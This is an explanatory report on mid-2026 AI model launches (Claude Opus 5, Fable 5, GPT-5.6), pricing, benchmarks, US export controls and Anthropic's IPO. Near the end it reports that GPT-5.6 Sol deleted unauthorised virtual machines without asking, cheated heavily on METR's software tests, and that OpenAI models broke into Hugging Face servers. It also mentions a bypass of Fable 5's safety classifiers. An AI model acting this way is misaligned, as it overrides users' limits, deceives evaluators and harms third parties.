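# The launch of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its rivals GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Anthropic's stock market listing

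## The companies, their models and how a company goes public

On July 24, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a large language model for everyday business work, at half the price of its best public model, Claude Fable 5. It was Anthropic's fourth new model in less than two months, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had made its GPT-5.6 models generally available fifteen days earlier. Google had just released several new Gemini models, as *Anthropic's new Claude model comes close to Fable 5* (Android Authority, 2026) reported, but Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and was gauging investors' interest, while OpenAI was delaying its own share sale.

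### What the three companies sell

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They sell subscriptions to their apps (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) and sell software developers access to the models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Google can fund its models from its huge advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies that depend on revenue from their models and money from investors.

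Few consumers use Claude. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use it weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. About 80% of Anthropic's business comes from companies. In April 2026 it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments firm Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The data covers only spending by Ramp's own clients, so it is a sample of the market.

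Much of that demand was for coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line and checking the results as it goes. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put its revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of coding by large companies at 54%. OpenAI's rival product is Codex, which Tarre (2026) listed in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* as a place to use the GPT-5.6 models, alongside ChatGPT and the API. Both companies also sold agents for office work such as spreadsheets, slides and document analysis.

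Companies that charge by the amount of text can earn more from agents than from chats, because one long task can use far more text. By the summer, customers had noticed the cost. An AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, though this account is second-hand. The worry was widespread, and Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". OpenAI promised that each generation of models would do more work at a lower cost.

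### Tokens, effort and the cost of a task

A model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Sellers quote two prices per million tokens, a lower one for the text the model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). Output includes the reasoning a model does before it answers, even if the customer never sees it.

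Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The input costs 25 cents and the output 37.5 cents, so output accounts for less than a quarter of the tokens but 60% of the token bill. Running the session on Anthropic's servers adds 8 cents. Agents reread the same instructions, files and earlier work at every step, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual input price for such text when it is stored. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens come from storage, the input costs 7 cents instead of 25.

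Customers can also set how hard the model works. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Opus 5: low, medium, high, extra high and max, with high as the default. At lower levels the model reasons less and uses its tools less often, which saves tokens and time at some loss of quality. At max it uses tokens without constraint. The setting does not fix a token budget. Even at low effort the model will reason about a hard enough problem, though less than at a higher level, so customers cannot predict the cost of a job from the setting.

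The cost that matters most to the customer is the cost per task, which is token prices multiplied by the tokens the task takes. Fable 5's token prices are exactly double those of Opus 5. The coding session above costs 62.5 cents in tokens with Opus 5. With Fable 5 it would cost $1.25 if it took as many tokens, and 62.5 cents if it took half as many. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the more expensive model gave a "lower overall cost per task". Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says that a more capable model often gets a task right in fewer turns and with less thinking.

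That is a seller's argument for its most expensive product, and Forlini reported complaints from businesses and developers that Fable 5 burned through their token budgets. Both experiences were probably real, since a strong model can save money on a hard task that a weaker one keeps failing but waste it on an easy one. The cost of a task can also fall by more than the price per token. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, is 20% cheaper per token, but Anthropic estimates in *Claude Opus 5.5* that typical work costs about 40% less, because the newer model uses fewer tokens and the price of stored text has fallen even more.

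### Anthropic's range in mid-2026

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Main use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | Everyday tasks, often in large volumes | Everyone, including free users |
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | Demanding coding and office work | Paying subscribers and developers |
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | The hardest and longest tasks | The public, with strict safeguards |
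| Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Cybersecurity and biology research | Approved organizations |

Anthropic also has an even cheaper line, Haiku. In July, Sonnet 5's price was an introductory offer due to rise to $3 and $15 on September 1, but Anthropic made the introductory price permanent on August 10. Opus 5 kept the price of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) described Fable 5 as a scaled-down version of Mythos 5. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an Opus model answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic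 calls this a fallback and said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved none. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards. Anthropic released it first to the partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software and infrastructure.

Besides its price, the Opus tier was attractive to businesses because its classifiers blocked less and Anthropic did not insist on keeping customers' data for 30 days, unlike with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to buy Fable for tasks that Opus struggles with, and otherwise to consider Opus for its speed and price.

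### What a benchmark score measures

All three companies advertise their models with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known solutions, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark no longer shows which is better, and testers call it saturated. Scores also depend on how the test is set up, so the same model can score differently under a different setup.

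The arrangement includes the testing software, or harness, which gives the model its tasks and tools and carries out its commands. In June, Anthropic had to correct a chart of Sonnet 5's results on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, because it had used a simpler method than usual that understated the model's performance. The usual method allowed 10 million tokens per task and let the model condense its earlier work as it went along. Different set-ups can also produce similar scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the public leaderboard and 52.3% with Anthropic's own set-up. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone moves a score, was about two points, so the difference isn't meaningful, and neither are many of the one-point leads in launch announcements.

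The number of attempts matters because models do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task, and the tester runs every task five times. The expected average score is 80%. If the tester counts only tasks that the model solves in all five runs, as the data company Toloka does on its leaderboard, the expected score falls to 33%. If one success in five is enough, it rises to almost 100%. Anthropic used the average of five attempts for its own run of Frontier-Bench, a coding test, in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

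Companies also tend to report results at the effort level where their model does best, which may not be the one that customers use or can afford. Opus 5.5 got its best Terminal-Bench result at extra high rather than max, the highest level. A chart that plots score against cost at every effort level is more informative than a single number, and Anthropic published several for Opus 5. With models that have safety classifiers, the tester must also decide how to handle blocked requests. On Frontier-Bench, Anthropic let Opus 4.8 take over blocked requests. The software company Zapier tested Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, its benchmark of business tasks, without a substitute model and counted each classifier intervention as a failure.

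### How a company sells shares to the public

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises IPOs in the United States under the Securities Act of 1933. In general, a company may not offer its shares to anyone before it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and may not sell them before the SEC declares that statement effective. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks to potential buyers.

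**The confidential draft.** A company normally begins by sending the SEC a draft that the public cannot see. SEC staff comment on it, and the company revises it. The SEC had long allowed this for "emerging growth companies", a legal category for smaller businesses, and in 2017 it opened the procedure to all companies. According to Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*, this lets a company watch the market during the review and delay or abandon the sale without public scrutiny.

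The company can say very little at this point. The staff guidance in the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) explains that a draft does not count as a filing, so the ban on offers still holds. The company may publish a limited notice under Rule 135. Anthropic's notice of June 1, 2026 announced the draft and the plan to sell common stock, stated that the number of shares and the price were not yet set, and added that none of this was an offer.

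**Early investor meetings.** As an exception to the ban, a company may "test the waters", before or after it files, by asking large professional investors, such as qualified institutional buyers, whether they would be interested in its shares. According to SEC guidance, only emerging growth companies may hold such talks under Section 5(d) of the Act, and Anthropic was far too big for that category. But Rule 163B, a regulation from 2019, extends the exception to companies of every size, according to a legal note on JD Supra. So Anthropic could discuss its business and possible share sale with big funds while the public had only the June notice to go on, though it could not yet sell the funds any shares.

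**The public prospectus.** The company must then publicly file its registration statement, together with the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before it starts its formal marketing. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* makes this a condition of the confidential review, and the law firm WSGR confirms that the condition still applies after the SEC loosened the procedure in 2025. The statement must be complete and include signed audit reports. For a private company such as Anthropic, this is the first time outsiders can check years of leaked and selectively disclosed figures against audited accounts. After this filing, the company may make offers, but it must generally make written offers through the prospectus.

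During the **roadshow**, which lasts several days, executives and the underwriters (the banks that manage the sale) present the company to investors, usually with a proposed price range. Investors indicate how many shares they would buy and at what price, but they are not yet committed to buying.

**Pricing.** The SEC declares the registration statement effective, and the company and its underwriters set a price based on investors' orders. Anthropic's offering completed both steps on November 18, 2026, at a price of $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). The price can fall outside the advertised range, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that Anthropic's was above it. The company receives money only for the new shares it sells. If early investors or employees sell existing shares in the same offering, they receive the proceeds from those shares.

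**The first day of trading.** The shares start trading on a stock exchange, typically the next morning, at whatever price buyers and sellers agree on. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to the Euronews headline *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A jump like that enriches the investors who got shares in the offering. It brings the company no extra cash and may be a sign that the company could have charged more. The offering closes a day or so later, when those investors pay for their shares and receive them.

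### The public benefit corporation

PBC in Anthropic's legal name stands for public benefit corporation, which The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* describes as a form of company that tries to balance social benefit with profit. It can have shareholders, make money and list on an exchange like any other company, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors legal cover for decisions that cost the company money, such as holding back a model they consider unsafe. It does not require a particular balance between purpose and profit, so anyone who buys the shares has to trust the directors' judgment.

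## June 2026: US government action holds back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market with an order that threatened criminal penalties. Two weeks later OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public at the government's request. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order in which President Donald Trump disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

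### The executive order of June 2

Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They then argued for weeks over how strict a government testing program should be and whether companies should have to take part, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made the program voluntary.

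Trump gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered, give officials access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

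Under the order, those 30 days come before a model's release to the other trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as the period before its broader release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The framework was not due until the start of August, so companies could not yet join it in June.

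### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on Tuesday, June 9, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the preceding weeks, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had then approved the release.

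At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license to export either model or give any foreign national access to it. The rule applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

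Lutnick wrote that he was acting because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw his letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The government had also learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass to the company only verbally.

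Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a bypass. It argued that recalling every model with such a flaw would essentially stop releases across the industry. Anthropic said two weeks of further testing confirmed its view. It had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong even before the company improved them.

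The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. Officials said that Amazon had raised its concerns and that Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had responded by naming it a "supply-chain risk". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on June 14.

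### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

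The difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send text to a server and get text back. The department's export control bureau had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. The law firm also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

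Commerce might have avoided the problem by adding the models to its list of controlled items. That was unlikely, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, because the category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to.

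### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

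According to Anthropic, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 30, and the company restored access to Fable 5 on Wednesday, July 1. Some sources give June 30 as the date it returned. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before going offline for almost 19 days. On June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

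Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new safety classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised officials early access to any model that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help them test it. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious bypasses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had also agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases.

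Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a bypass is. The government had no agreed scale to consult on June 12. Anthropic proposed scoring a bypass higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same.

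Anthropic had strong reasons to resolve its dispute with the government. It had announced its draft registration for an IPO eleven days before Lutnick's letter, and Bove observed that the risk of the government switching off its models could interfere with the offering.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 he talked to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release it at first only to a small set of government-approved partners, to give them time to build the testing framework. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked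 an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials were reacting to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter.

OpenAI complied. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. Axios reported that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) described a process in which OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback, which is compatible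 with both versions.

OpenAI publicly presented its decision as voluntary but unwelcome. It wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Altman was blunter, posting that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned an open launch for that day, as Adam Conner recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

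CAISI ran the review, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, 2026). On July 7 a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9. The framework meant to govern such reviews was still unfinished.

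### Licensing in practice

Critics soon called this a licensing system. Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created one. But he argues that together the steps gave the president control over the standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it. OpenAI did consent, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government force its rival's models offline.

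Some critics on the right agreed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told reporters that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules". Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

The administration maintained that the framework was voluntary and that the controls on Anthropic were a separate national security measure. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). The text of the order supports the administration on the law. An article in Just Security argued that Trump could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped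 him if he had tried. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but still started building what such an agency would need, above all a government test of when a model becomes dangerous.

The order did not require a license, but in practice both companies waited for the government's permission. If Reuters' source is right, the government had approved Fable 5 before it went on sale, but Lutnick still acted three days later. A license with published conditions and a right of appeal would have protected Anthropic better.

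Much of the dispute is therefore about procedure. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reported that officials had explained parts of it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had excluded models that anyone can download. The text was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it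 prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Two disrupted release calendars

The interventions took Fable 5 off sale for almost 19 days just after its launch and delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days. They also shortened Anthropic's lead. Fable 5 was on sale for 11 days before GPT-5.6 arrived, three in June and eight in July. It would have had 17 days if the government had left both companies alone and OpenAI had kept to June 26. OpenAI also lost the chance to hold an open launch on that date, while Fable 5 was offline.

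Both companies had their strongest public models on sale from early July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 23 days after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to later models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, which added a step before their release.

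## July 9, 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on Thursday, July 9, after thirteen days of restricted preview. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost much less to run, and OpenAI made that saving its main selling point. The same day, it launched a new desktop app and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks.

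### Three models and their prices

Sol is the flagship, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The number marks the generation and the name marks the tier. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the tiers are durable and each can advance at its own pace. OpenAI's documentation, which the blogger ndurner (2026) quotes in *GPT 5.6 release*, matches Sol to earlier models with no suffix and Terra to the old "mini" models.

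| Model | Price per million tokens at launch (input / output) | Price after the summer's cuts | One-hour coding session at launch prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 from August 21 | 70 cents |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 from July 30 | 35 cents |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 from July 30 | 14 cents |

The last column shows what Anthropic's example coding session would cost, assuming every model needs the same number of tokens. It would cost $1.25 with Fable 5 and 62.5 cents with an Opus model. Sol's list price was far below Fable 5's but slightly above the Opus tier's. Terra was the bigger bargain for existing customers, since OpenAI had described it in June as competitive with GPT-5.5, its previous flagship, at half the price.

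Users on the Free and Go plans got Terra, but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users could choose any of the three models there, and also got Sol in ordinary chats.

### Max and ultra

GPT-5.6 also came with two new settings for hard problems. "Max" gives one model more time to reason than the extra high setting, so it can explore alternatives, check its work and revise it. "Ultra" splits a task among agents that work in parallel, four by default. It uses more tokens but can give a better result or finish sooner.

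OpenAI compared ultra with a single agent on three benchmarks. Ultra raised the score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro (finding security flaws). These gains are only two or three points, but the one on Terminal-Bench cut failures by more than a quarter. OpenAI credited the 92.2% BrowseComp score to Sol in the text of its launch post without mentioning that it took four agents.

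Every agent's tokens count towards the bill, so ultra makes most sense when a task divides easily or time is short. Codex users needed at least a Plus subscription to use ultra, and ChatGPT Work users needed Pro or Enterprise. Max was available to anyone with GPT-5.6 in either product.

### Coding and office work

At launch, OpenAI published the scores below for Sol, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compiles the two indexes, and Sol ran at max on both.

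| Test | What it covers | Sol | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index v1.1 | Coding agents, several tests combined | 80 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.8% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long engineering tasks in real code | 72.7% | 67% | 69.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 64.6% | 59.4% | 80% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks in 55 fields | 52.7% | 46.9% | 40.5% |
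| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work (Elo rating) | 1,748 | 1,494 | 1,760 |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | General ability, several tests combined | 58.9 | 54.8 | 59.9 |

Sol leads Fable 5 on four of the seven tests and trails on three. Two of the gaps are tiny. One is a 12-point Elo lead for Fable 5, which means it would win about 52% of head-to-head comparisons.

Fable 5's biggest lead is on SWE-Bench Pro. The day before the launch, OpenAI published an audit estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suggested that Sol's score might explain the timing. OpenAI's estimate could still be right, in which case Fable 5 must have passed some broken tasks to reach 80%, and part of its lead may come from flaws in the test. But Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%, also beat Sol.

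OpenAI gave more prominence to Agents' Last Exam, where it claimed a lead of 13.1 points over Fable 5. That lead is based on the score of 53.6 given in the text of the launch post, but the results table lists 52.7%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also beat Fable 5 on this test, despite trailing it by five points on the Intelligence Index, so the test seems to suit OpenAI's models unusually well.

OpenAI's more striking claims were about cost. It said Sol at medium effort beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam by 11.4 points for about a quarter of the cost, and Terra and Luna both beat Fable 5 for about a sixteenth. On the Intelligence Index, Sol came within a point of Fable 5 for roughly half the cost and in 61% less time. OpenAI estimated its own models' costs and speeds by simulating how they behave in normal use, and warned in a footnote that real results "may vary substantially".

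OpenAI also reported that Sol scored 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and that Opus 4.8 scored lower while using far more output tokens. It gave no result for Fable 5 on this test.

### The 54% claim

Altman told CNBC (2026) that day that Sol was "54 percent more token efficient on agentic coding tasks". This is the best-known number from the launch, but it does not appear in OpenAI's launch post. Altman compared Sol only with "other models out in the world", while the title of CNBC's video clip described a comparison with Anthropic's latest model.

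"54 percent more efficient" plausibly means 54% fewer tokens, because OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Sol used less than half as many output tokens as Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index. It could also mean 54% more work per token, but then the saving would be only 35%.

On the same index, OpenAI put Sol's cost at about one-third below Fable 5's, so customers would save less than 54%. The prices suggest a larger saving than one-third. Sol's input tokens cost half as much as Fable 5's and its output tokens 60% as much, and it produced less than half the output, so its bill should have been under half of Fable 5's if both models had read the same amount of text. Sol probably read more, or made less use of the discount for stored text. Counting only output tokens can therefore make a model that reads a lot look less expensive than it is.

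### Cybersecurity and science

In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI compared Sol mainly with GPT-5.5. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, so ordinary customers cannot get the same performance. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Sol scored 73.5%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The scoring is generous because, according to OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a model gets credit for each step towards a working attack, and a step counts if the model manages it in any of five attempts.

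ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. Sol solved 24.9% of the challenges within two hours, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called this almost double, but the increase is about two-thirds. With six hours, Sol reached 33.7%, which OpenAI's results table lists next to GPT-5.5's two-hour score.

Sol scored 28.7% on GeneBench Pro, a set of long genomics analyses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. On LifeSciBench, a broader life sciences test, Sol scored 59.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 50.4%. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of the GeneBench comparison because Anthropic's safeguards make the model refuse most of the questions. Those refusals may matter more to a biologist than any score. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Sol scored 83%, behind an Anthropic model at 87.8%.

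### High but not Critical

OpenAI decides what safeguards a model needs under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for abilities that could lead to severe harm. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds:

- **High** means that a model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.
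- **Critical** means that a model creates a new kind of threat. In biology, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a single high-level goal.

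A Critical rating has much heavier consequences for OpenAI. Under the 2025 framework, the company must have safeguards even while such a model is in development, and must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more capable than earlier models in both fields but below Critical in each, so these requirements did not apply. It rated all three models High in both, the first time its smaller models had reached that level.

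Most of the evidence came from Sol's failed attempts. In biology, Sol scored below OpenAI's chosen threshold on all three tests of protein and DNA design. On the first it scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, about the same as GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had Sol search for days for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and got partway to an attack with some of them, but never produced a complete attack. OpenAI attributed this to Sol's poor judgment about which leads deserved more work.

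Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how much had changed. The security firm Irregular found Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger at attacking systems. Britain's AI Security Institute saw a clearer improvement. In its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, although the sample was small and the network was simpler than a real one. Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than successful ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that better prompting or longer runs could bring out more ability than its tests had found. OpenAI later concluded that its next model, Astra, met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

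OpenAI added a system that monitors the internal activity of Sol and Terra as they generate text, to keep attackers from using the abilities rated High. If this activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it. OpenAI said that its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but admitted that they would interfere with some legitimate work. Users could resend a blocked request to a weaker model, and verified security professionals could apply for looser restrictions.

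OpenAI reported that in coding work Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user inside OpenAI had authorized it to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran the cleanup on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. The evaluator METR detected so much cheating by Sol in its software tests that it did not consider the result a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI linked both findings to Sol's greater persistence and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

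Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The intrusion was still in the news when Opus 5 appeared on July 24 (Fortune, 2026).

### ChatGPT Work, the desktop app and Sites

ChatGPT Work lets an office worker hand over a whole task, such as explaining why a department overspent. The agent gathers the figures from connected apps and files, breaks the job into steps and produces a spreadsheet or a set of slides. It can work for hours, repeat a job on a schedule, and request approval before important actions. The news site thenews.pk described it as a competitor to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for the same kind of work.

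ChatGPT's Work feature grew out of Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for work other than software development. OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows, which combined chat, Work and Codex and had a built-in browser. The app was available on every plan, including the free one. On the web and on phones, Work went first to Pro, Enterprise and education customers, with Plus and Business to follow within days.

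OpenAI also released a public test version of Sites, which turns a user's work into a web page or small web app that OpenAI hosts at its own address. A team could use it for a project tracker or a sales dashboard, and ChatGPT can update the page when the underlying information changes.

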